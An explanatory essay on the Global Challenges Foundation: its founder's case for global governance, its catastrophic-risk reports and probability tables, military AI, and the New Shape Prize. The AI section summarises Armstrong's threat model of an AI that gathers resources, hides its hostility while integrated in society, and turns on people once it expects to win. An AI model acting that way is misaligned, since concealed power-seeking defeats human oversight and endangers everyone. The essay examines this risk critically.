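# The Global Challenges Foundation: its work on catastrophic risk and global governance

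## The founder and his argument for new global institutions

The Global Challenges Foundation is a non-profit organisation in Stockholm that works to improve how the world makes decisions about its largest dangers. The Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy founded it in 2012. It focuses on global catastrophic risks, which are possible events or processes, such as a large nuclear war, that threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. It proposes to address these risks through global governance, meaning the institutions, treaties and rules through which states and others make decisions that cross borders. These range from the United Nations to a fisheries treaty between a handful of countries.

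Most of the foundation's outlook comes from its founder's reasoning, which he published three years before he funded the foundation. Its 2015 risk report, *12 Risks with infinite impact*, by Stuart Armstrong and Dennis Pamlin, credits his work as its basis.

### From the stock market to catastrophe

Szombatfalvy (1927–2022) came from Budapest. According to the foundation's biographical page, *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he began studying law after the Second World War, switched to art because it was then the least politically sensitive subject, became a professional illusionist, and fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule. There he went to business school and began investing, at first on the side. According to a Business Insider Nordic article that An-Najah National University (2017) reposted, he earned an average return of 30 per cent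 a year over 45 years. He assessed risk by making an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast for each company, and he looked for cheap shares with little danger of a large loss.

Szombatfalvy was already thinking about world order while he was still trading. In the foreword to his book *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* (2009), the Swedish politician Anders Wijkman recalls that Szombatfalvy telephoned him during the Brezhnev and Reagan years, when Wijkman worked for the Red Cross. Szombatfalvy offered to pay for a feature film against nuclear weapons and in favour of a new world order, and hoped Wijkman could get a director such as Ingmar Bergman, but nothing came of it. He wrote the book, which is short, after leaving the market, and claims no scientific expertise in it. In 2012 he gave SEK 500 million, reportedly about half his fortune, to create the foundation.

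The founder was bothered that people who insure houses or run airlines estimate risks before they decide, while governments facing far larger dangers mostly don't. He argued that the size of a risk depends on the damage as well as the probability, so an unlikely disaster can deserve the most attention. He also argued that the largest dangers make one another worse, and that no existing institution has the authority to make decisions about them for the whole world. He concluded that better decision-making structures would reduce all of them at once.

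### Why an unlikely disaster can matter most

Szombatfalvy uses the insurer's formula for ordinary losses. The cost of rebuilding a house, multiplied by the yearly probability of a fire, is the fair premium before the insurer adds its own costs and profit. The same calculation can rank public dangers. In an invented example, a river floods one year in two and kills 1,000 people each time, while a new disease has one chance in 10,000 of appearing each year and would kill a billion. The floods kill an average of 500 people a year and the disease 100,000. Hardly anyone alive is likely to see the disease, yet halving its probability would save, on average, a hundred times as many lives as ending the floods.

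The ranking depends on the disease's probability, which nobody can observe. Unlike floods, a disease that has never appeared has left no records. If its probability were one in ten million, its expected toll would drop to 100 deaths a year and the flood would be the bigger problem.

Szombatfalvy thinks the multiplication formula fails when money cannot replace what is lost. He gives the example of a couple who borrow heavily to send their daughter abroad for treatment of a rare and often fatal illness. He thinks hardly anyone would believe the couple would borrow less if her chance of dying were a sixth as large, or a thirtieth. For losses of this kind, he argues, the main question is whether the probability is negligible, meaning so small that people in general behave as if it were zero. If it isn't, he considers any sacrifice smaller than the potential damage reasonable.

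He uses aviation to find where people draw that line. Passengers accept about one crash per million flights, and he doubts that commercial flying would exist at one crash per thousand. He then tabulates a survey of 43 climate experts, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and finds that those who felt qualified to judge put the chance of Greenland losing all or almost all its ice at an average of 20 per cent with warming below 2.7 °C and 67 per cent with warming between 4.7 and 8.7 °C. He argues that even if the experts had only a one per cent chance of being right, the risk would be well above what travellers tolerate.

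That comparison is flawed because one crash per million is the risk of a single flight, and a traveller may take hundreds, while the Greenland figure covers the whole period up to 2200. Correcting for this narrows the gap considerably, but 20 per cent is still far from negligible. The reasoning about the sick child is harder to defend as a guide to policy. A government has to divide a limited budget among several possible catastrophes, and a rule that justifies almost any sacrifice against each of them does not help it decide how. Szombatfalvy partly recognises this, since he warns that it would be "completely wrong" to treat a larger and a smaller probability of disaster as equivalent. But comparing them requires going back to multiplying. The insurer's version of his claim is sounder, and it is enough to support the rest of his case.

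### Dangers that feed one another

The book names four "mega-problems": climate change, other environmental damage, political violence (above all with weapons of mass destruction) and poverty. Population growth is an underlying cause of all four. The foundation kept the same five concerns when it announced a US$5 million competition for new models of global decision-making, in its press release *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016). Artificial intelligence is not among the five, and the book never mentions it. The foundation later took up the subject, and its annual report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022) has a chapter on AI.

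Szombatfalvy draws mostly concrete connections between global problems. More people need more farmland, so they clear forest, and deforestation accounts for about a fifth of carbon dioxide emissions. A farm that feeds one family cannot feed the families of several heirs. War deepens poverty and diverts money and political attention from other problems. By his figures, yearly aid to developing countries came to 7 per cent of world military spending. Shortages can also grow faster than the population. If a district needs 100 units of water but has only 90, a 10 per cent rise in population increases its need to 110 and doubles the shortfall.

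This supports treating the dangers together, but Szombatfalvy's own data also point to a conflict between reducing poverty and limiting climate change. Emissions were 12.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in the richest countries and 0.4 tonnes in the poorest, with each group making up 15 per cent of the world's people. If the poor escape poverty by the route the rich took, climate change will get worse. Szombatfalvy acknowledges that the earth could not support everyone at the living standard of wealthy countries. An institution in charge of all these problems would therefore spend much of its time trading one off against another rather than reducing them all at once.

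He is most categorical and least convincing on population. He calls its growth the most important cause of poverty and says that having more than two children cannot count as a human right. Yet he also lists poverty as one of the main reasons why birth rates stay high, and his tables show natural growth of 0.36 per cent a year in the richest countries against 2.26 per cent in the poorest. That pattern fits development slowing population growth at least as well as it fits population growth preventing development. His practical proposals are education, health care, jobs for women and family planning, which are milder than his language suggests.

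### The missing decision-maker

The founder argues in the book that new institutions are needed because global problems require global action, which requires global decisions. He claims that only a supranational body, whose decisions bind even states that disagree, can make such decisions, and that no effective body of this kind exists.

The world relies instead on voluntary agreements between governments, which Szombatfalvy considers a poor substitute because talks drag on while the problem grows, national interests shape the outcome, and nobody can punish a state that breaks its word. His main evidence is climate policy. Emissions kept rising after governments signed the climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. He calls the 2009 Copenhagen summit a fiasco and notes in the revised English text that the Cancún meeting a year later brought no binding agreement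 on emissions. The 2015 Paris Agreement, reached after the book was written, also relies on voluntary pledges. Reuters reported in 2016 that those pledges still left the world heading for at least 2.9 °C of warming.

He argues that in a world without nuclear weapons, the conventional forces of the United States would outmatch everyone else's, so any nuclear power that distrusts American intentions has reason to keep its warheads. He concludes that disarmament cannot come before a system that settles disputes between states, and that negotiating harder over warheads will not create one.

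In an open letter for the competition, which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, Szombatfalvy wrote that the international system of the post-war years was "no longer fit for purpose". *The Challenges of the 21st Century* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) likewise calls present mechanisms of international cooperation "largely inadequate". Those who agree on the problem may still favour different remedies. *Academics call for more powers for international organisations* (Scholte, 2023) reports a group of researchers' conclusion that bodies such as the UN and the European Union should get more powers, which is a much smaller change than creating a new world authority. Szombatfalvy was close to this view himself, since he thought the logical route led through a thoroughly reformed UN.

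The claim that nobody has a mandate is also too strong. The UN Security Council can already bind every member state on matters of peace and security, although any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. No institution has comparable authority over climate change or poverty.

The weakest part of Szombatfalvy's argument is his claim that *only* a supranational body can take global decisions. The best counterexample is the stabilised hole in the ozone layer, which he himself listed in a 2016 Global Challenges Foundation press release among the achievements of human ingenuity that gave him hope. Sovereign states achieved this under the existing system by negotiating and ratifying the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

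Szombatfalvy's book already contained a reply to this objection. He suggests that ozone was an easy case because researchers found the cause quickly, the danger was imminent and the remedy was fairly cheap. He also quotes the chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, as calling it "pure dumb luck" that industry had used chlorine rather than bromine, which would have destroyed the layer over the whole globe. Replacing fossil fuels is a much bigger job than replacing some refrigerants and spray propellants, and one success in an easy case is weak support for relying on treaties in hard ones.

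This is a fair answer, but it weakens his case. If treaties work when the remedy is cheap and the danger obvious, then cheaper clean energy or a better-informed public might achieve much of what he wants from a new institution. The Montreal Protocol also has features of both treaties and supranational bodies, which he treats as distinct. As a last resort, it allows a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every party. States agreed to this within one narrow field. Szombatfalvy's best hope for the near term was similarly narrow, a supranational organisation only for climate change, and the protocol is better evidence for that than for his larger proposal.

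### Whether states would obey

Szombatfalvy's larger idea is what he calls a global legal order. A neutral assembly would decide global questions, international courts would settle conflicts between states, and a supranational force would replace national armies. He rejects a "united states of the world". Countries would remain, but their sovereignty would be limited wherever their conduct harms others. Members would not have to be democracies, because that condition would exclude China and prevent talks from starting.

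The states that block decisions today might refuse to accept such a body, or to obey it afterwards. *Global Challenge of the Global Challenge* (2016), a critique on the website Laetus in Praesens, notes that many earlier reform schemes came to nothing. To explain why, it cites the Global Policy Forum, an organisation that follows the UN, which says that the most powerful governments usually oppose a robust institution and often use their power to block change. A world police force could enforce decisions once it existed, but it would not get powerful states to sign up. A vote in an assembly would not remove the dispute over who pays for cutting emissions, because some states would lose the vote and can foresee that.

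Szombatfalvy replies that states will cede sovereignty when voters understand the risks. In the interview that An-Najah National University reposted, he told young readers to demand action from elected politicians and vote out the incompetent ones. That might work in Sweden or Germany, but it has no effect on the undemocratic governments he insists on including. He adds that a global order serves every country's interest, comparing countries to organs that can't stay healthy in a diseased body. But a shared interest has never been enough to make states go first. One of the epigraphs in his own book compares disarmament to a party at which nobody wants to arrive first.

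Rob Bailey of the London think tank Chatham House raised a separate difficulty when he told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that there was not enough time for grand plans on climate change even if the politics allowed them. He did think new institutions could help handle the consequences, such as food shortages and migration. Szombatfalvy answers the objection about time well when he writes that governments should go on negotiating by the present methods while they build the new order.

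Szombatfalvy's most careful reply concerns abuse. A body that commands the world's only army could do enormous harm if one faction captured it, and by his own reasoning about irreplaceable losses, even a small chance of that should weigh heavily. At one point he dismisses such worries, calling the disadvantages of a global legal order "almost non-existent" in theory. Elsewhere he asks for a "watertight" design. If nobody can produce one, he would estimate the risks of the best design available, compare them with the risks of leaving states fully sovereign, and adopt the design only if its risks were clearly smaller. He thus applies the investor's method to his own proposal and makes its promised benefit something to test. He could not run the test in 2009 because, as he conceded, nobody seemed yet to have drawn up a detailed proposal.

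## How the reports measure catastrophic risk and treat AI

Szombatfalvy complained that governments rarely estimate the largest dangers before deciding what to do about them. In February 2015 the foundation tried to supply the estimates itself in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, also titled *12 Risks with infinite impact*. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the chapter on the individual dangers, AI among them. Dennis Pamlin, who managed the project for the foundation, wrote and edited the rest, including the probabilities.

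### What counts as infinite

Pamlin and Armstrong call an impact infinite if all human life ends, or if civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They don't expect any of their twelve risks to cause an infinite impact directly, so they define a lower level of damage, the infinite impact threshold, at which a disaster could set off a chain of events that ends in one. For example, a nuclear war might cross the threshold by killing a large part of humanity, and famine and failing states might then prevent the survivors from rebuilding.

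Experts suggested the fairly quick death of two billion people as a tentative threshold, but the report does not apply it consistently. Its test for leaving out tsunamis and chemical pollution is two billion people "negatively affected", and for ecological collapse it is two billion people suffering. Pamlin puts the number of people living in poverty at about two billion, so by the loosest of these tests the world has already reached the threshold.

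Pamlin does not mean "infinite" mathematically. He chose the word because ordinary economic tools fail when nobody is left to benefit from them. Economists usually discount future losses, which means counting a loss for less the further away it is, partly because money invested today can make later generations better off. That does not work if there are no later generations. For readers who need a number anyway, he assumes 50 million more years of humanity, lives of 100 years and six billion people alive at a time, which makes three quadrillion future people. At $28 million a life, a figure he takes from the American judge Richard Posner, he prices their loss at $86 sextillion. (The multiplication actually gives 84.)

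A finite loss allows risks to be compared, even if the dollar figure looks absurd. If the loss were infinite, a chance of one in three million would count as much as a chance of one in ten, and nobody could rank the risks. Pamlin comes close to that position when he writes that no gain can outweigh even a small probability of an infinite loss. Szombatfalvy's rule about the sick child had the same problem.

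### How twelve risks got onto the list

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute led the literature search, which produced a bibliography of 178 works and 40 publications that survey several dangers at once. The researchers could obtain only 22 of the surveys. They added ten annual World Economic Forum reports as a single entry and counted how many sources mentioned each danger. Climate change had the most mentions, with 21, and AI had 11. The researchers then looked at the websites of 19 organisations that work on several global dangers.

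In January 2014 the foundation held two workshops on the draft list, one with risk researchers in Oxford and one with people from finance in London. The participants removed nothing and added global system collapse, a breakdown of the world's economic and political systems. The list left out dangers that were too limited, that nobody could do anything about (such as a nearby gamma-ray burst) or that other entries already covered. Szombatfalvy regarded population growth as a cause of all the main problems he identified, but the report treated it as a background trend.

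Counting mentions measures how much attention a danger gets from people who write surveys, and these people read one another's work. The researchers also counted generously, treating a discussion of nuclear weapons in general as a mention of nuclear war. This is a reasonable way to avoid overlooking dangers, but it does little to show that any of them could end civilisation.

The list also falls short of the report's own standard. The report describes it as covering risks for which peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact, but it gives no such estimate for ecological catastrophe, global system collapse or "future bad global governance", which includes a worldwide dictatorship. Armstrong remarks that nations would have to coordinate to build any system of global governance, good or bad. The foundation deserves credit for listing bad global governance as a risk,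 since global governance is its own remedy. But Szombatfalvy had wanted to compare the risks of a new world order with those of the present one, and the report gives no number for that comparison.

### The probabilities

Each risk has two probabilities, one for reaching the threshold and one for an infinite impact. Both cover the next 100 years, except for climate change, where Pamlin uses 200 years because the effects come long after the emissions.

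| Risk | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate |
| Global system collapse | no estimate | no estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
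| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Future bad global governance | no estimate | no estimate |

The gap between the columns reflects humanity's estimated chance of recovery. Only one in 50,000 pandemics that cross the threshold is expected to end in an infinite impact, because a disease leaves infrastructure and most of the natural world intact. The figure for nuclear war is one in 1,000, while for AI the two columns are identical.

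The evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Astronomers can calculate the asteroid figures from past impacts and the objects they track, whereas Pamlin calls the AI figures "guesstimates by interested experts". He and Armstrong describe all the numbers as "placeholder estimates", to be refined later by methods such as simulation and structured questioning of experts, and Pamlin warns that some could change by orders of magnitude. He published them anyway because he thought that people who see no number tend to plan as if the probability were zero. That is a good reason, though people repeat a number from a table much more readily than the warnings around it.

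### AI as an all-or-nothing danger

Armstrong's argument about AI begins with software that can do human jobs. Its owners could make as many copies as they wanted, and it would get faster as computers improved. If it became good at computer research, it could improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. Armstrong calls this an intelligence explosion. Such a system would probably try to acquire more intelligence and resources, because both help with almost any goal. He argues that it would end up building a world without people unless its goals described the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail.

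He then argues that with AI, extinction is more likely than a lesser disaster. A system this capable would turn on people only if it expected to win, and until then it would stay integrated in society. If it could bring down civilisation, it could also kill the survivors. Pamlin's two equal ranges follow from this reasoning.

The argument applies to a single system far more capable than its opponents. Armstrong also describes a case where extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and many AIs of different abilities coexist. He expects economic upheaval there and possibly AI-enabled warfare, and he allows that people might contain an attack by a weaker system or one that had to act too early. Such a war could kill two billion people without killing everyone. The threshold figure for AI should therefore be higher than the figure for infinite impact, and the table leaves this out.

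The evidence for the range is weak. Pamlin cites a 2008 survey by the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg and a 2013 blog post, including its comments. He acknowledges that the only available estimates came from a small group, many with "a passion for AI". The range is also of little use for setting priorities, because it runs from zero, which would make AI the smallest danger in the table, to a figure that would make it the largest by a factor of 100.

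Armstrong's chapter also raises a doubt about the foundation's central idea. He thinks global coordination would clearly help if many AIs of similar strength emerged. But if the first group to build a powerful AI gained a decisive lead, that group's decisions would matter more than the state of international relations. A new world institution would then help only if it could influence the group beforehand, and he thinks regulation would be very hard to design before anyone knew what form AI would take.

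### A tenth of humanity, and the car-crash comparison

Pamlin had rejected "global catastrophic risk" as a name for his category because people used it for anything from a few thousand deaths to the end of civilisation. The foundation adopted the term a year later. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) defines a global catastrophe as something that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population" (quoted in ScienceAlert) or do comparable harm. That was about 740 million people at the time, little more than a third of the earlier threshold. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts this definition with a far lower threshold proposed by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who would count any disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars.

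AI was less prominent in the 2016 report. According to Gizmodo, the report ranked nuclear war and pandemics as the most likely catastrophes and put AI in a second group with climate change and geoengineering. The bioethics site BioEdge quotes its warning that AI could cause massive disruption "in the longer run". Much of the change came from the shorter time frame, since the 2016 report covered the most serious threats of the next five years and Pamlin had looked a century ahead. The Covid-19 pandemic began within those five years, but it killed well under one per cent of the world's population, so it was not a global catastrophe by the report's definition.

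Most of the press coverage was about something else. The authors had written that a person would be "more than five times as likely" to die in an extinction event as in a car crash, as BioEdge reported. Fortune (2016) set out the sum. An American's chance of dying in a car crash is 1 in 9,395 a year, or about 0.01 per cent. The chance of human extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, a figure that comes from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. If that chance stays the same every year, the probability of getting through a century is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, and the probability of extinction is the remainder:

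1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but Stern assumed the 0.1 per cent figure rather than deriving it from studies of asteroids, pandemics or wars. He had to decide how much weight his economic model should give to the welfare of people in the distant future. He thought the main good reason to count it for less was that those people might never exist, so he included a small yearly chance of human extinction. An equally round figure of 0.01 per cent would put the chance over a century at about one per cent, close to an American's lifetime risk of dying on the road.

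*The Atlantic* had based an article on the comparison. After a critic on Tumblr objected, an erratum to the report acknowledged that the figure was a modelling assumption and that the report should have made this clearer. The magazine then corrected its article, but its correction note gave the yearly chance of extinction as .01, which is ten times too high. At that rate, extinction within a century would be more likely than not.

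The foundation's table from the year before should have raised doubts about the 9.5 per cent figure. Without AI, the table's infinite-impact column adds up to about 0.14 per cent, about three-quarters of it from the row for unknown dangers. Three rows have no estimate, so the total is incomplete, but 9.5 per cent is still roughly 70 times as much. The two reports agree only if the risk from AI is close to the top of its range, and the 2016 report did not rank AI among the most likely threats.

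### Military AI in the 2026 edition

The foundation's later reports continued to cover AI. The 2018 edition had separate chapters on the danger and on how to govern it, and the 2022 edition had one chapter on AI. The AI chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, published in December 2025, has a narrower subject, AI in military decision-making. Denise Garcia (2026), who wrote it, is a political scientist at Northeastern University in the United States and a member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The web version of the chapter, *AI in military decision-making*, also identifies her as an adviser to the foundation.

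Garcia is mainly concerned about decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Armed forces already use them in operations. Supporters expect them to improve targeting and reduce casualties. She worries that systems trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations the data did not cover, which are common in war. An enemy can also hack a system or feed it false information.

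Speed makes these faults more dangerous. If one side can process information and respond faster, its rivals feel they must keep up, and everyone has less time to notice a mistake. Garcia fears that in a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders might authorise a response in advance, before they understood what was happening. Faster analysis could in principle give leaders more time to think, so her argument depends on competition using up the time it saves. That seems likely in battle, where delay can be fatal, but less obvious for a political leader who can choose to wait.

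She considers the use of AI in nuclear command and control the gravest danger. An early-warning system could raise a false alarm, and new software gives hackers new ways to break in. AI could also undermine a country's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that believes an enemy's AI can locate its hidden missiles may be tempted to fire them before it loses them.

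Garcia also describes an accountability gap. The law of war requires people to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain and take precautions. These duties require judgement about context. A commander who follows a recommendation without being able to see its reasoning hasn't really exercised that judgement, and after an unlawful strike it may be unclear whether the commander, the manufacturer or someone else is responsible.

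These mechanisms are plausible, but Garcia offers little evidence of how large their effects are. She describes no incident, war game or experiment in which a decision support system made a conflict worse, and she lists her sources at the end without linking them to particular claims. She also gives no probability to replace the 2015 placeholder.

She writes that states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2017, with all the major military powers taking part. They work by consensus and have produced no binding agreement. They still disagree about what counts as meaningful human control of a weapon and about how the law of war applies to decision support systems.

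Middle powers and small states have led a separate effort, with summits on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024. The summit documents set out voluntary principles, as does a political declaration that more than 50 states have endorsed. The third effort is in the UN General Assembly. By Garcia's figures, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while 165 supported one on military AI in 2024 and two opposed it.

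The treaty talks face the same obstacle that Szombatfalvy's critics pointed to. The powerful states take part in Geneva, and any of them can block a decision. Garcia notes that the General Assembly could take over the talks and decide by a two-thirds majority, but that the major military powers might then refuse to go along. So far, the large majorities in the General Assembly show what most governments want, but they do not bind the states with the most advanced military AI.

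Garcia recommends permanent forums for cooperation, confidence-building measures, more openness about military AI, legal accountability, technical safeguards, and attention to law and ethics from the start of design. The last idea closely resembles the approach of the commission she belongs to, which called its 2025 report *Responsible by Design*. She does not propose a supranational body. Her proposals are sensible but general. She considers nuclear command the gravest danger but makes no specific recommendation for it, such as a rule that only a human may order a launch.

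Garcia's call for openness also conflicts with a finding that Armstrong reported in 2015. She argues that secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst and race harder. *Racing to the precipice*, the 2013 paper that Armstrong summarised, models competing teams that can skip safety precautions to finish an AI sooner. In the model, the outcome is safer when the teams do not know how far along the others are. The two positions are compatible if states share how they test and control their systems but reveal less about how capable those systems are. Garcia does not make that distinction.

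### The missing danger

Garcia warns that people could lose control of a war in which machines on both sides react to each other, but she does not discuss the main danger in Armstrong's chapter, a general AI system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can stop.

There is a good case for her choice of topic in a report for an organisation devoted to global governance. Military AI is already in use, and states have agreed to discuss it, with meetings, draft rules and votes that a report might influence. Armstrong's chapter gave regulators much less that they could use.

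That last point was stronger in 2015, when Pamlin wrote that nobody could describe a working AI in detail. By December 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose AI systems, and governments could examine real models and the companies that build them. Garcia's topic also fits the foundation's definition of a catastrophe imperfectly. A faulty targeting recommendation can kill many civilians, but it is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity unless it leads to nuclear war, which the foundation has treated as a separate risk since 2015. Her chapter is therefore mostly about how AI could make an existing danger worse.

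Yet AI has the highest upper estimate for the end of civilisation in the foundation's only full table of probabilities, because of the risk of loss of control. The estimate was poor, and the foundation could reasonably have revised it or explained why it no longer took the danger so seriously, but Garcia's chapter does neither.

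## The New Shape Prize and the surveys of public support

In November 2016 the foundation offered US$5 million for the kind of detailed proposal that Szombatfalvy had found missing. It launched the competition as the Global Challenges Prize 2017, which soon became known as the New Shape Prize. In its online library, the foundation calls it the world's largest competition in the social sciences.

### What entrants had to design

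The foundation wanted a structure for making decisions about all its main concerns together, with institutions, rules, appointments and controls, rather than a plan for cutting emissions or dismantling warheads. According to the call for entries, reprinted in AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017*, states had to be able to adopt the model "within the foreseeable future". It therefore had to be acceptable to major states, the wider international community and a good part of the public. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, quotes a further condition that models could not depend on controversial political changes inside countries, such as every state becoming a democracy.

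Entrants had 9,250 words, including up to 2,750 to argue that their model met seven criteria:

- Core values: decisions serve the good of all humankind and respect the equal value of all people.
- Decision-making capacity: decisions come without crippling delays.
- Effectiveness: the model has the means to ensure that decisions take effect.
- Resources and financing: it has enough people and money, and raises the money fairly.
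- General security: it guarantees international security and protects nations and ethnic groups from attack.
- Flexibility: it can revise its own structure.
- Accountability and transparency: it can hold decision-makers to account and stop abuses of power.

Effectiveness and security conflict with acceptability, since powerful states tend to oppose any institution strong enough to bind them. The foundation expected trade-offs and promised to judge how well entrants handled them, but it did not weight the criteria.

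Whitfield welcomed the task but criticised its list of dangers, which left out existential risks and the threats emerging in the 21st century. The omission was less serious than he suggests, because entrants also had to explain how their model would manage emerging risks. One shortlisted entry, which did not reach the final, proposed a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks. The foundation files the proposal under UN reform in its *New Shape Prize Library*.

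### From 2,702 entries to 14 finalists

The foundation first planned to close the competition in May 2017 and announce the results that November. It later extended the deadline to the end of September and moved the final to the following spring. By then it had 2,702 entries from 122 countries.

Regional panels read all the entries, and a global panel chose about a hundred semifinalists and then 14 finalists, according to the International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group whose director was a semifinalist, puts the number of semifinalists at around 60. The finalists included a Princeton student who proposed a model based on clubs of states, a group of scientists and lawyers who wanted legal recognition of the earth as a common home, and people with schemes based on insurance, patents and city leagues.

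They presented their ideas at the New Shape Forum in Stockholm from 27 to 29 May 2018, before more than 200 participants. Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance at the University of Massachusetts Boston, chaired the jury, whose members included Anote Tong, a former president of Kiribati. The jury chose three winners.

### A new UN Charter

Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff proposed the most ambitious of the three winning models. Their paper, *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, proposes letting the UN General Assembly pass laws that bind member states, mainly on security and the global environment. The Assembly would have 758 representatives, with 40 each for China, India and the United States and one for each of the 40 smallest countries. National legislatures would choose the representatives for the first eight years.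 Voters would choose at least half for the next eight, and all of them after that. A second chamber, drawn from civil society, would begin as an advisory body.

An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council, and no member would have a veto. Important decisions would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16. The International Court of Justice could rule on any legal dispute between states without their consent. A UN force of 500,000 to a million professional soldiers, with a larger reserve, would back these institutions.

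Dahl and colleagues suggest that states pay 0.1 per cent of GDP, which would have raised $75.5 billion in 2016. They also estimate that a standing force of 800,000 would cost about $70 billion a year. The force would therefore use nearly the whole budget, unless the UN also adopted one of the global taxes they mention.

Adoption is a bigger problem, because the five permanent members of the Security Council can block any change to the Charter, and this one would take away their veto. Russia would get 10 of the 758 seats, and Britain and France five each. If the five refuse, the General Assembly could try to abolish their power over amendments, but that is also an amendment they can block. As a last resort, willing states would found a new organisation without them, as states did with the International Criminal Court. It could start work, but it could not bind the countries with most of the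 world's nuclear weapons.

The plan also fits the foundation's rules badly. Electing every representative by a genuine popular vote would require political change in China and other undemocratic states, which is close to what the rules excluded. The three authors reply that a severe crisis can make an impossible reform possible, as the Second World War did for the UN. That is true, but adoption would then depend on the kind of disaster the model is supposed to prevent.

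### A UN that hands over its work

Natalie Samarasinghe, then head of the United Nations Association in Britain, based her proposal on what states might accept. In *A Truly Global Partnership* (2018), she calls Security Council reform a "red herring" and proposes no changes to the UN Charter.

States govern the UN's agencies, funds and programmes. Her first change would double the membership of their governing bodies and divide the new seats equally among businesses, NGOs and youth organisations. An agency with 193 member states would add 64 members from each group. Her model is the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have sat beside governments since 1919. Existing members would elect the new ones by a two-thirds vote, so a little over a third of the states could block an NGO that embarrassed them.

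Her second change concerns development work, which she says takes about three-quarters of the UN's funding. Each agency would list the tasks that others could do, and companies and NGOs would bid for them. The UN could then concentrate on jobs that few others can do, such as settling conflicts and handling complex emergencies. Together, the two changes would create a conflict of interest, since businesses would help decide which tasks to contract out and could then bid for them. Samarasinghe relies on expert vetting, performance reviews and public scrutiny to control this.

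She also overestimates how much membership dues would raise. She calculates that ten companies with revenues of $5 billion each would raise $500 million a year by paying 0.01 per cent, but the correct figure is $5 million. Raising $500 million would take a rate of one per cent, which far fewer companies would pay for a vote in a UN agency.

States could adopt this model one agency at a time, which is its main advantage. But it would give the UN no new power over a government that keeps burning coal or building warheads. It would reduce catastrophic risk only indirectly, if a less burdened UN became better at preventing wars.

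### Deliberation from below

Soushiant Zanganehpour, a social entrepreneur, wanted to bypass national governments. In *AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (2018), he describes a system in which citizens write policy themselves. Citizens would log in with an identity recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital record that is very hard to alter. They would then draft proposals anonymously, while AI tools found facts and improved the text. Other people would debate the proposals online, and software would search their comments for points that opposing groups agreed on. Simulators would estimate each proposal's costs and side effects.

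The most popular ideas would go to a "ministry of ideas" and then to a citizens' parliament for a city, a country or the world. A global parliament of mayors would also develop policies, with their residents' approval. The system would first be tested in special economic and political zones. Supporters would at first lobby existing governments to adopt the results, but Zanganehpour expects the new institutions to replace the old ones eventually.

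He explains the software much better than the transfer of power. No government would have to adopt a proposal, however many people supported it, and his court would hear only parties that had opted in. A blockchain can protect an identity record from tampering, but someone, at present usually a state, still has to check that the person registering is real and has registered only once. He also assumes that ordinary citizens are more willing than their leaders to make sacrifices for humanity. He presents this as something the system would test, which is fair, but the case for the whole model depends on the assumption.

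### The missing money and the judges' discretion

The three winners received $600,000 each, for a total of $1.8 million. The foundation had promised to distribute the $5 million "in its entirety", with at least $1 million for the best "entry or entries". The awards met the second promise if several entries could share the $1 million, but the total was $3.2 million short of the first. Democracy Without Borders pointed out the shortfall at the time without giving a reason, and the foundation does not appear to have published one. The foundation did announce that it would support further work on the ideas, but nothing indicates that it used the rest of the prize money for this.

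The Charter proposal was a joint winner. The foundation's pages on *A truly global partnership* (2018) and *AI-supported global governance through bottom-up deliberation* (2018) describe each as one of three winning submissions. The International Environment Forum, of which Dahl was president and Groff a member, says that the Charter proposal "came in first", but its own report describes three equal awards.

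In *Rise of the Prize*, Kyle Evanoff, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that a good prize needs an objective test. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, and anyone could check whether a team had done it. No such test exists for whether an essay describes a workable world order. Even excellent judges misjudge unfamiliar ideas, so a contest like the New Shape Prize can easily reward the wrong ones.

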